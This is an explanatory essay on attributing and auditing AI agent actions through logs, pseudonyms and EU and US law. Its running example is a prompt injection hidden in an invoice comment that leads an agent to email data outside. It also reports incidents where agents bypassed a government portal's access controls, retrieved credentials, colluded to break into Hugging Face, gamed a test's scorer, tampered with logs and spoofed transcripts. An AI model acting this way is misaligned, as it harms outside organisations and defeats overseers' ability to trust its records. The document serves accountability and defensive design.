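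Codex used to generate logs and traces from the same events, so turning on traces could also send prompts and tool data to the tracing system. Lin separated the two in *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a March 2026 code change, explaining that OpenAI's security team wanted detailed logs while its engineers wanted traces to find out what was slow. Detailed content now stays in the logs, and traces keep mainly durations, sizes, counts and error types. Traces also no longer include the user's email address or account identifier, so they can't show who was behind a call.

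This division is sensible, because a trace can show how long a slow query took without recording the password it used. But the `log_user_prompt` setting could mislead an administrator. When it is off, which is the default, the logs hide the text of prompts but still include tool arguments and output.

### What investigators lose when the arguments are gone

OpenAI and Elastic both log detailed content internally, for good reasons. According to OpenAI, ordinary security software can show that Codex started a process or changed a file, but not why. An AI system at OpenAI reads the original request, tool calls, approvals and results, and helps the security team separate expected behavior from mistakes and real threats. At Elastic, Niemi uses arguments to look for unusual commands and unauthorized access to data. But both companies sell products that benefit from this kind of logging, and neither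 reports how many investigations would have failed without the arguments.

For Priya's task, the loss depends on the question:

| Question | Allowlist without arguments | Selected facts from the arguments | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the invoice table? | Yes, from `target` | Yes | Yes |
| Did it read the suppliers' bank accounts? | Unknown | Yes, from the column names | Yes |
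| Who received the email? | Unknown, unless `target` holds the recipient | Yes | Yes |
| Why did it write to an outside address? | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, from the supplier's hidden instruction |

Most of the useful evidence doesn't require the full arguments. The recorder can parse each call, store selected facts and discard the rest. For the query, it could also keep the structure of the command and replace the values:

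```
"columns": ["supplier", "amount"],
"query_shape": "SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices WHERE status = ?"
```

This shows that the agent didn't request the bank accounts, and the password never reaches the log. The company has to write a parser for each important tool. The recorder should mark any call it can't parse as `unparsed`, so that nobody mistakes a missing column for proof that the agent didn't read it.

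The hidden instruction is harder to preserve, because it was in a tool result. If the finance system keeps the original invoice, the log needs only the invoice's identifier and version. If the text came from a web page that may change, the company has to store a copy so it can explain the agent's behavior later.

Shell commands can't be reduced to a few safe facts. A log that records only that the agent ran `curl`, a program for sending web requests, reveals almost nothing about what the agent did, but any token is likely to be in the rest of the command. For agents that use a shell, the company may need to run the full text through a detector that removes the secrets it finds, then keep the result in a separate encrypted store that only the few people who investigate incidents can access. The detector will miss some secrets, so the agent should have only short-lived credentials.

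## Privacy and the legal duties to keep or delete logs

A log without a single password can still reveal a lot about Priya. Suppose she works in the EU, and someone searches the tool-call log for her email address. One week might look like this:

```
Mon 08:41  web/search     "notice period after five years"
Tue 12:16  calendar/read  free time on Thursday afternoon
Tue 22:52  mail/send      jobs@other-employer.example
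Wed 09:03  travel/search  trains to Lyon on Thursday, back by 19:00
Fri 06:00  finance-db     unpaid invoices
```

These entries suggest that Priya is looking for another job, and they show whom she wrote to and when she may have an interview. A manager who used the log to measure her working hours would get them wrong. The entries seem to show that she works late and starts early, but the Friday query is a scheduled run that took place while she was asleep.

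Priya's employer owns the agent's log, which can reveal more than a browser history because people tell agents what they are trying to do. Flanagan contrasts visits to several airline websites with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets the traveler to a job interview without the traveler's employer finding out.

An email address also makes the log easy to combine with other records, because the same address appears in her chat account, her calendar and many outside services. The log contains other people's data too, including the email address of the colleague who received the invoices but never used the agent.

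### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes AI for recruitment, workforce management and credit checks, and Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that finds and emails invoices is very unlikely to fall under either annex. But Annex III also includes systems for monitoring employees and evaluating their performance, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If Priya's company used AI to rate its staff from the tool-call log, that system could be high-risk even if the invoice agent isn't.

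*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, or to monitoring of the system's operation by the organization that uses it. Article 12 doesn't generally require the log to name the user. The aai-institute, which publishes an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log in Sharif's format, which has no dedicated field for the person who made the request, might still comply.

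The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches camera footage for a face. Its log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Even here, the Act requires the names of the people who checked the match, and the officer who requested the search may not be one of them. Article 12 does not impose a general duty to log agents under a human identity.

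Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A Taylor Wessing summary of providers' duties gives the same period but attributes it to Article 12, which contains no retention period. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

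Article 26(6) applies to logs that the AI system generates automatically, so it probably doesn't apply to a database's own log. A company could therefore comply by keeping its tool-call log for six months, even if it deleted the database log after 30 days. For the other five months, its investigators would have no independent record to check the tool-call log against.

### The postponed dates and the systems they leave out

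The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready.

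Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Before the law passed, Soares (2026) reported critics' concerns about this in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave the example of a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 and could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

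How long agents stay exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change in design. Developers often replace an agent's language model without changing the surrounding software. If regulators count that as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long. If they don't, a company could run a high-risk agent for years without any duty under Article 12 to log its actions.

### Rules that do require individual identification

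Some sector rules are stricter about identity. In the United States, section 164.312 of the HIPAA Security Rule requires health organizations to give each user a unique name or number for identifying and tracking them, and to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. If Priya worked at an American hospital and her agent read patient records through `svc-agents`, that account alone wouldn't let the hospital track her.

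The rule allows a number, so the hospital doesn't have to put an email address in every record. The rule also predates AI agents and requires the identity of the user, so a borrowed login could appear to satisfy it, as it did with NIST's older requirement.

Kühlewind and Birkholz cite SOX, the US law on company accounts, and PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, as requiring financial transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. A log entry such as "payment executed" doesn't meet that standard by itself, because it doesn't link the payment to anyone's instruction or approval.

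### What the GDPR asks of the same log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to Priya's log, whether or not her agent is high-risk. Three of its principles matter most here.

Purpose limitation requires the company to collect data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. If the company created the log to investigate security incidents, it can't simply give the log to managers for performance reviews. The company could easily break this rule by accident, because searches that help the security team are also useful to managers.

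Data minimization limits the company to the data it needs. *Signposts From Luxembourg* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) summarizes a January 2025 case in which the Court of Justice of the EU applied this strictly. The court held that a railway couldn't require customers buying tickets to choose "Mr" or "Mrs", because the title wasn't objectively indispensable to providing the journey. The case wasn't about employee logs, but a company should expect to be asked in a similar way why it needs each field. It can easily justify an account identifier, but the readable email label beside it is harder to justify, and the full text of every prompt is harder still.

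Storage limitation means keeping personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the company has to choose one and justify it. A sensible policy would delete prompts sooner than the basic facts of each call, since prompts reveal the most about Priya and are seldom needed to show which agent sent an email.

Priya may also ask the company to erase her data. This right has exceptions, including for data the company needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim, so an employee under investigation can't normally use it to destroy evidence.

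| Rule | Must the log identify the user? | How long? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | No, except the people who verify results in remote biometric identification | No period in this article |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | No | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| HIPAA Security Rule, section 164.312 | Yes, by a unique name or number | No period in this section |
| GDPR | No | Only as long as the purpose requires |

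The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to keep. Disagreements arise over keeping more than the minimum, such as when a security team wants to keep five years of prompts in case they prove useful.

### Monitoring staff

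Employees can't easily refuse their employer, so their consent is usually a weak legal basis for monitoring. Companies tend to rely instead on a legitimate interest, such as security, which they must weigh against employees' interests. The GDPR lets each EU country add its own workplace rules, so a log that is acceptable in one country may need changes or prior consultation in another.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him for private use of a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania hadn't adequately protected his privacy, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. A company that logs prompts should therefore tell employees about the logging before they start using the agent, and a general notice about "system logs" is probably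 too vague.

Article 26 of the AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers are also expected to use the provider's information about the system when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people. The GDPR requires this assessment for some kinds of processing.

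### Deleting a record from a log that can't change

Hash chains and transparency logs are designed to reveal deletions, which makes them awkward to use under a law that requires deletion. Individual erasure requests are only a small part of the problem, because every record about Priya must be deleted when its retention period ends, even if she never asks.

Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, finalized its guidelines on personal data in blockchains in July 2026. The guidelines are relevant here because a blockchain is also an append-only log. The Board's April 2025 draft advised against storing personal data in a blockchain where this would conflict with data protection principles.

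The usual solution is to store the content elsewhere and put only a salted hash of it in the log:

```
in a separate store:   content, s
in the log:            c = SHA-256(s || content)
```

Here `content` is the sensitive part of the record, such as Priya's identifier and the recipient's address, and `s` is a random salt that the gateway creates for that record alone. The hash chain covers `c`, the record number and the time. To check the record, an auditor takes the content and the salt from the separate store, calculates the hash and compares it with `c`. To erase the record, the company deletes the content and the salt. The log still contains `c`, so the rest of the chain remains valid.

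If a short record is hashed without a salt, anyone who has the hash could recover the record by hashing likely combinations of employee and tool until one matches. If the company hashes the record with a random 256-bit salt, nobody can test a guess once every copy of the salt has been destroyed.

Backups may still contain the content and the salt, so the company has to delete those copies too. After the deletion, an auditor can confirm that record 119 existed but not what it contained, and a dishonest company could remove embarrassing evidence and call it a privacy measure. Each deletion should therefore add an entry to the log with the record number, the reason and the person who approved it.

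Kühlewind and Birkholz want standard formats to allow hash-only entries in transparency logs, but warn that such an entry still reveals when an interaction took place. If only one person uses an agent, the entries may show when that person was working.

A simpler method for routine expiry is to start a new section of the log each month. When October's records expire, the company deletes that section and keeps only its final hash, which is the starting value for November's section. This method can't remove a single record early, so a company that expects individual erasures still needs the separate store.

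### Replacing Priya's name with a code

A company that has to keep a record can still limit who learns whom it is about. A pseudonym is a code that stands for a person, with the link between the two stored separately. For Priya's query, it would work like this:

1. The gateway reads her immutable identifier from the verified token and sends it to a small mapping service.
2. The mapping service finds her code, `p-7f3a`, or creates a random one if she is new. The code shouldn't be a plain hash of her email address, which anyone with a staff list could guess.
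3. The gateway writes `p-7f3a` in the person field and leaves out the readable label.
4. A security analyst later notices that `p-7f3a` sent invoice data to an outside address. He can search for everything else the agent did under that code without knowing whose it is.
5. If he needs the name, he submits a request with a reason. A second person, preferably outside the security team, approves it.
6. The mapping service returns the name and records that it did so.

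The last step produces a record in another log:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T10:22:40Z",
  "opened_by": "analyst-12",
  "approved_by": "privacy-office-3",
  "code": "p-7f3a",
  "reason": "case 882: invoice data sent outside"
}
```

Someone other than the analysts has to read this log, or it won't deter anyone. The company also has to protect the mapping table against loss, because without it an investigator can't trace the code back to Priya.

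Anyone who can read both the gateway's log and the mail system's log can work out who is behind a pseudonym. For example, the gateway records a message from `p-7f3a`, and less than half a second later the mail system records one from `priya.nair` to the same colleague. That match links Priya to the code and to everything her agent has done under it. Investigations depend on the same matching. Changing the code every month limits what a match reveals to one month of activity, and fewer people can make the match if access to both logs is restricted. Free text can also identify her, such as when a prompt ends with "Thanks, Priya".

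### When a coded record is still personal data

Replacing a name with a code doesn't by itself exempt a record from the GDPR. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. It gave some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes instead of names, and kept the means of linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told people Deloitte would receive their data.

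The court held that coded data can remain personal for the organization that made the codes and be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone, as McCann FitzGerald explains. Whether the data is anonymous for the recipient depends on whether it has realistic and lawful means of identifying people. The duty to inform people, however, depends on the original organization's position when it collects the data, according to the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026).

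Priya's employer has the mapping table, so its log remains personal data, and all the rules on purpose, retention and erasure still apply. The log might not be personal data for an outside company that stores it, if that company has no access to the table and the records contain no other clues to her identity. Mondaq's *Pseudonymisation et qualification de donnée personnelle* describes this as a strict condition and says the separation must be effective, documented and verifiable. Priya's employer would still have to tell her about the outside company.

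A French case shows that a stable code and exact times can help identify people. In February 2026, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld fines totaling €1.8 million against three Cegedim group companies that ran large health databases they considered anonymous. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *French Supreme Court Rules On Pseudonymisation vs Anonymisation* (2026) lists what made the patients identifiable, including age, sex, illnesses, precise consultation dates and a unique code that connected each patient's visits. A tool-call log usually lacks the medical details, but it also has a stable code and precise times, and often the addresses of the people Priya writes to.

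The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymization, also from July 2026, propose three tests. According to Hunton, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to the same person's record in another dataset, or infer something specific and meaningful from it. Data that fails a test needs further assessment. A log meant for attribution fails the second test by design, because investigators use it by linking its records to other logs. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* adds that the EDPB expects AI, including agents, to make identification cheaper over time, so a log that seems safe today may not stay safe.

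The European Commission has proposed writing the court's approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, in a package separate from the similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal would narrow the definition further than the court had. By July 2026, the member states' compromise text had reportedly dropped the change. Priya's employer would gain little from it anyway, because the holder of the mapping table can identify her under either version.

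### One identifier everywhere, or one for each service

If every service receives `p-7f3a`, an investigator can collect Priya's activity with one search. So can anyone else who obtains logs from several services, even without knowing her name at first. The alternative is a different code for each service, with all of them in the company's mapping table:

```
finance system    p-7f3a
mail system       p-c190
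travel website    p-2e84
```

The travel website and the mail provider can no longer combine their records by comparing codes, but they can still match them on any other identifier they share, such as `del-17` if the gateway sends it to both. The gateway therefore has to create a separate correlation identifier for each service and store the links between them itself.

Even a pseudonymous chain reveals something to outsiders. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the information passed along with a request can show a task's rough size and structure and who took part earlier. They suggest replacing the chain with a single opaque identifier when a request leaves the company, and keeping the mapping only inside the company. The travel website's log would then contain one meaningless value, which the company could still trace back to Priya and both agents.

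Giving a person a different code in each service slows investigations and makes some patterns harder to see. If a company uses 12 services and its security team suspects `p-c190` in the mail log, the team needs the other 11 codes before it can search for the rest of that person's activity. The team has to make more requests to the mapping service, and if the mapping table is lost, the logs can't easily be joined.

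A theft that nobody has noticed yet is harder to deal with. An employee who has an agent copy a few documents from each of the 12 services appears in the logs as 12 different people, none of them doing anything unusual. A company can have a protected program link the codes and report only suspicious combinations, but that program has access to everything the separate codes were meant to hide, so it needs at least as much protection as the mapping table.

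Inside one company, a single pseudonym that changes every few months seems the better compromise, because the company already has the mapping table and its investigators need to search across systems. Each outside service should get its own pseudonym for each person. These services rarely need to know that two requests came from the same person at another company, and Priya's employer can't control what they do with that information.

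## What the logs can establish about responsibility

When the mapping service returns Priya's name, the security team knows whose authority the agent used. Her manager will probably want to know whether she did something wrong, and a name alone can't answer that. Someone who reads an entry that names her might draw any of four conclusions:

| Conclusion | Evidence in Priya's complete record | Why it could still be wrong |
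|---|---|---|
| The agent used this account | The gateway and the database both recorded `svc-agents` | Someone altered both logs |
| Priya asked for the task | Her sign-in, her verified token, her prompt and the delegation identifier | Someone else was using her unlocked laptop |
| Priya intended this action | A prompt that asks for it | The agent did something the prompt doesn't cover |
| Priya is answerable for the action | Only some of the relevant facts | It also depends on her duties and on what she could control |

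For the task Priya set, the complete record is good evidence of the account, the request and the intent. She asked for last month's unpaid invoices and an email to her colleague, and the agent did both. The record is weaker evidence of her intent about details. Priya didn't choose the columns in the query, so if the agent had also emailed the suppliers' bank account numbers, the log would not show that she wanted them sent.

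Whether Priya is answerable depends on rules as well as facts. If company policy requires employees to read every message before an agent sends it, she may have to answer for an email she never intended. Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. A log helps mainly with tracing, and Priya can't challenge an entry that only the security team can read.

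### When the instruction comes from an invoice

Suppose the supplier's hidden instruction works and no rule blocks the message. The gateway's log would contain three calls:

```
09:14:07  query  finance.invoices           person=c52a...  del-17  allow
09:14:31  send   billing@outsider.example   person=c52a...  del-17  allow
09:14:52  send   colleague@example.com      person=c52a...  del-17  allow
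```

The agent sent the message to the outsider while working on Priya's request, with authority she had given it, so her identifier and `del-17` belong in the entry. But she didn't choose to send that message and may not know it exists. A reader who takes the person field to mean "who decided this" will accuse her of a leak.

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on text from an outside source. They consider it a form of the confused deputy problem, where a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. They analyze such cases with two separate graphs of the same task. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can go.

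The two emails look the same in the delegation graph, since the authority for both runs from Priya through the agent to the mail system. They differ in the provenance graph because Priya named the colleague, whereas the outsider's address came from the supplier. A log that records only identities captures the delegation graph but not the provenance graph.

The same three lines fit other explanations. Priya could have typed the outside address into her prompt, or the model could have taken it from an old email by mistake. She could also have written the instruction into the invoice herself so she could later blame an attack. The stored prompt would show whether she typed the address, and the finance system's edit history might show who wrote the instruction.

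### What approvals and records of input add

The runtime can record part of the provenance automatically. When the model produces an email call, the runtime searches everything the model has read for the recipient's address and adds the result to the record:

```
{
  "event_id": "ev-81c5",
  "delegation_id": "del-17",
  "tool": "mail/send",
  "target": "billing@outsider.example",
  "target_found_in": ["invoice 2217, version 3, comment field"],
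  "approval": {
    "source": "person",
    "text_shown": "Send the invoice list to the billing contact?",
    "answered_after_ms": 900
  }
}
```

The `target_found_in` field helps Priya a lot, because it shows that the address was in a supplier's comment and not in her prompt. Ordinary software fills in the field by searching for the address, so it doesn't depend on the model's explanation. But the search would miss an address that the supplier had encoded or split up.

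Finding the address in the invoice doesn't prove that the comment caused the email. An investigator can test this by repeating the task on a fake mail system, with and without the comment. A model's output varies, so one run of each isn't enough. If the agent sends the message in 18 of 20 runs with the comment and in none of 20 runs without it, the comment is very probably the cause. This test requires the stored inputs and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

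An approval is evidence of intent only for what the person could see. Priya clicked "Yes" after 0.9 seconds, in response to a question that didn't include the address. Her click shows that she agreed to send the list to someone, but it is weak evidence that she agreed to send it to `outsider.example`. If the screen had shown the full address with a warning that the address came from an invoice, her approval would be much stronger evidence against her. The log should therefore store the exact text of the question, because an entry with only "approved by Priya Nair" would make her decision look much better informed than it was.

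### Who should answer for the leak

The supplier who typed the instruction is obviously at fault, but the company may not be able to prove who that was. It still has to decide how much responsibility falls on Priya, on itself and on the agent's developer.

There are good reasons to hold users responsible. Priya chose to use the agent and knew best what she wanted from it. If users were never responsible for what their agents did, an employee could have an agent steal data and then blame the software. Holding users partly responsible also gives them a reason to check an agent's work. These arguments would be strong if Priya had dismissed a clear warning or told the agent to follow any instructions it found in the invoices.

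They are weaker here because she had little control over the risk. She hadn't seen the comment, and she didn't decide to let an agent that reads outsiders' text also email outsiders. Surapani and colleagues assign such decisions to the deployer, the organization that selects the model and tools, sets the policies, provides the credentials and takes operational responsibility. Priya's company could have prevented the leak with one rule about recipients. It can also bear the consequences of a mistake more easily than an employee can. The company could argue that it can't foresee every task and has to rely on its staff to follow their training.

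The developer influences how readily the agent obeys such text, and prompt injection is a well-known weakness. But a developer with thousands of customers doesn't know that this customer has connected an agent to both its invoices and outside email. A developer who explained the risk and supplied a recipient filter has a better defense than one who advertised the agent as safe to leave unattended.

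The deploying company should usually bear most of the responsibility for an injected instruction, because it chose the combination of tools that made the attack possible. Logging under a human identity can push the blame toward the user instead. The only person named in the record is Priya, who had the least control over the outcome. The administrator who let agents email outsiders and the engineer who left the address out of the approval screen don't appear. Approvals make this worse if a company adds them mainly so it can blame whoever clicked "Yes".

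One remedy is to record who was responsible for the rule that allowed the call:

```
"policy": {
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "agents-may-send-mail",
  "rule_version": 4,
  "rule_owner": "mail-security-team",
  "last_reviewed": "2026-03-11"
}
```

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that companies link each meaningful action to the agent, the person or system that initiated it, the authorization context at the time, and the environment and policies under which it ran. For the field that identifies the person, `on_behalf_of` is a better name than `performed_by` because it shows whose authority the agent used, without suggesting that Priya took the action herself.

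### How many companies can trace an agent's actions

Many companies can't yet trace every action to a person, so they can't begin this discussion. The 28 percent figure that Surapani and colleagues cite comes from an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. According to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), Strata Identity paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Strata sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, so it benefits if companies worry about the results.

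The Alliance reports that 28 percent of respondents can reliably trace agent actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. Strata Identity's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026) changes this to tracing actions "back to a human sponsor". A company whose records always end at `svc-agents` could truthfully say that it traces actions to a system, so the share that can always trace actions to a person may be lower than 28 percent.

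Another 46 percent of respondents said they could trace actions in some environments, 9 percent couldn't do it at all, and 16 percent were unsure. These answers don't show that 72 percent of companies have no traceability. They are also the respondents' own assessments. A stronger study would pick an agent's action at random at each company and ask the company to find the person behind it.

The survey also found that 45 percent of respondents had end-to-end session tracing and 43 percent had context-aware audit logging. Both shares are well above 28 percent, so many companies seem to have tracing tools that don't cover all their systems or don't reliably link actions to a person. To compensate, companies ask people to approve agents' actions, most often access to sensitive data (69 percent) and system changes (68 percent). The Alliance considers this a short-term safeguard that becomes a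 bottleneck.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a second survey, done for the identity company Aembit, in which 68 percent of organizations couldn't clearly tell human activity from agent activity. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the same 68 percent as unable to distinguish the two "very clearly". If "very clearly" was the top answer on a scale, the 68 percent includes companies that can distinguish them fairly well.

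In the same survey, 43 percent of organizations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31 percent said agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity. So the two misleading log entries for Priya's query, `svc-agents` and `priya.nair`, result from common practices.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In two incidents in 2026, investigators had to use records to work out what AI agents had done without a request from any ordinary employee. One involved Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

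OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model with research questions. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it bypassed the access restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

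Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check |
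| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs Australia's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the intrusion to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and its discovery to 11 August. It counts 84 days from the intrusion until OpenAI notified the agency.

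OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The records connected the agent's actions to its assigned task. Services Australia's systems hadn't alerted anyone, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why.

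After the notification, the agency searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its text in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) says the model did retrieve credentials. An agency that relied only on the first account might have left those credentials in use.

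TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data with the help of AI, and has contacted more than 100 organizations. Contact from OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke into anything. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI is working through the records month by month.

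OpenAI had the evidence in June but didn't find it until August. A small index of the outside systems each run contacted would probably have made the search faster, because investigators could have started with the unexpected addresses instead of reading whole runs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In an attack on 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where AI developers store and share their work. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the Australian case, by contrast, the operator knew about the intrusion for weeks before the victim did.

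METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, jointly investigated how AI agents behaved during a test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats and also tried to tamper with logs.

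noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary summary, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that 700 agents took part in the attack, and that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The spoofing is a practical reason to keep the record where the agent can't change it.

Investigators also gave different accounts of the agents' purpose. OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. noze reports that METR concluded the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. The records seem to be much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

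At least one agent refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes its reasoning, in which it called another agent's conduct malicious. Someone reading a log that identified all 1,200 agents only as "OpenAI agents" couldn't tell this one from the 700 that joined the attack.

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, according to beSpacific (2026), which reprints the opening of their report. A reader commenting on the report still criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms of access, and wanted a neutral investigator with full editorial independence. The criticism is fair, because when a company controls the only detailed logs of its own agents, outsiders can establish only what it lets them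 examine.

### Would a user's name have helped?

No OpenAI employee is known to have asked an agent to enter the Medicare portal. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian lawmakers that the models acted "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Recording the employee who started the training run as the requester in the log would have repeated the mistake of blaming Priya for the supplier's instruction.

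It would be more useful to name the person responsible for the run and whoever allowed it to use the live internet, because those names would help OpenAI find out how its safeguards failed. Services Australia mainly needed to know that the requests came from OpenAI and whom to contact. OpenAI's gateway could add a company name, a run identifier and a contact address to every outgoing request, in a form the agent can't change. With those details, the agency could have matched its log to OpenAI's much sooner, if it had noticed the activity.

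Such a label wouldn't cover every route. On another Australian government site, OpenAI's agents retrieved data through third-party browsing and download services, which might not pass the label on.

A delegation chain would also have missed much of the Hugging Face attack, because an agent that joined after reading another agent's message hadn't received any authority from that agent. The log should record such a message as a trigger, as it should a supplier's email. Logging all 1,200 agents under the same employee's name would hardly have helped investigators. To reconstruct how the attack spread, they needed a separate identifier for each agent and a record of the messages it had read.

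METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. A user's name doesn't help answer either question.

### Does accountability depend on auditing or on blocking?

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, because the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence. They write the result of an audit as:

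```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)
```

For the leaked invoice list, a complete verdict would contain:

- `s`, the action: the agent sent the list to `billing@outsider.example`.
- `c`, the context: it did so during Priya's request, after reading invoice 2217.
- `ν`, the policy result: the message violated a rule against sending invoice data outside the company.
- `r`, the responsible component or chain: the agent acted under Priya's delegation, but the instruction came from the supplier's comment.
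- `σ`, the integrity of the evidence: hashes linked the records, and another department kept the latest hash.

Each part needs its own evidence, so a log can cover four of them very well and still not support a verdict. The identity log of Priya's task would give an incomplete `r` because it wouldn't contain the supplier's part.

The argument is useful but partly true by definition, because Nian and colleagues' formal version requires the auditor to reach the verdict from the record alone. Ordinary accountability is less strict. Priya's manager can interview her, and a law or contract can make a company pay for damage without establishing which component caused it. Australia's prime minister could demand an explanation from OpenAI while the investigation was still under way, but he needed to know that OpenAI's agent was involved, and the government learned that from OpenAI's records. It is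 easier to defend the more modest claim that without some trustworthy record, nobody knows whom to hold accountable.

The responsibility that Nian and colleagues measure is also mostly causal. One of their measures is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, for example from the user through an agent and a tool to a service. Even if a company scored 100 percent, people could still disagree about whether Priya, her employer or the developer should answer for the leak.

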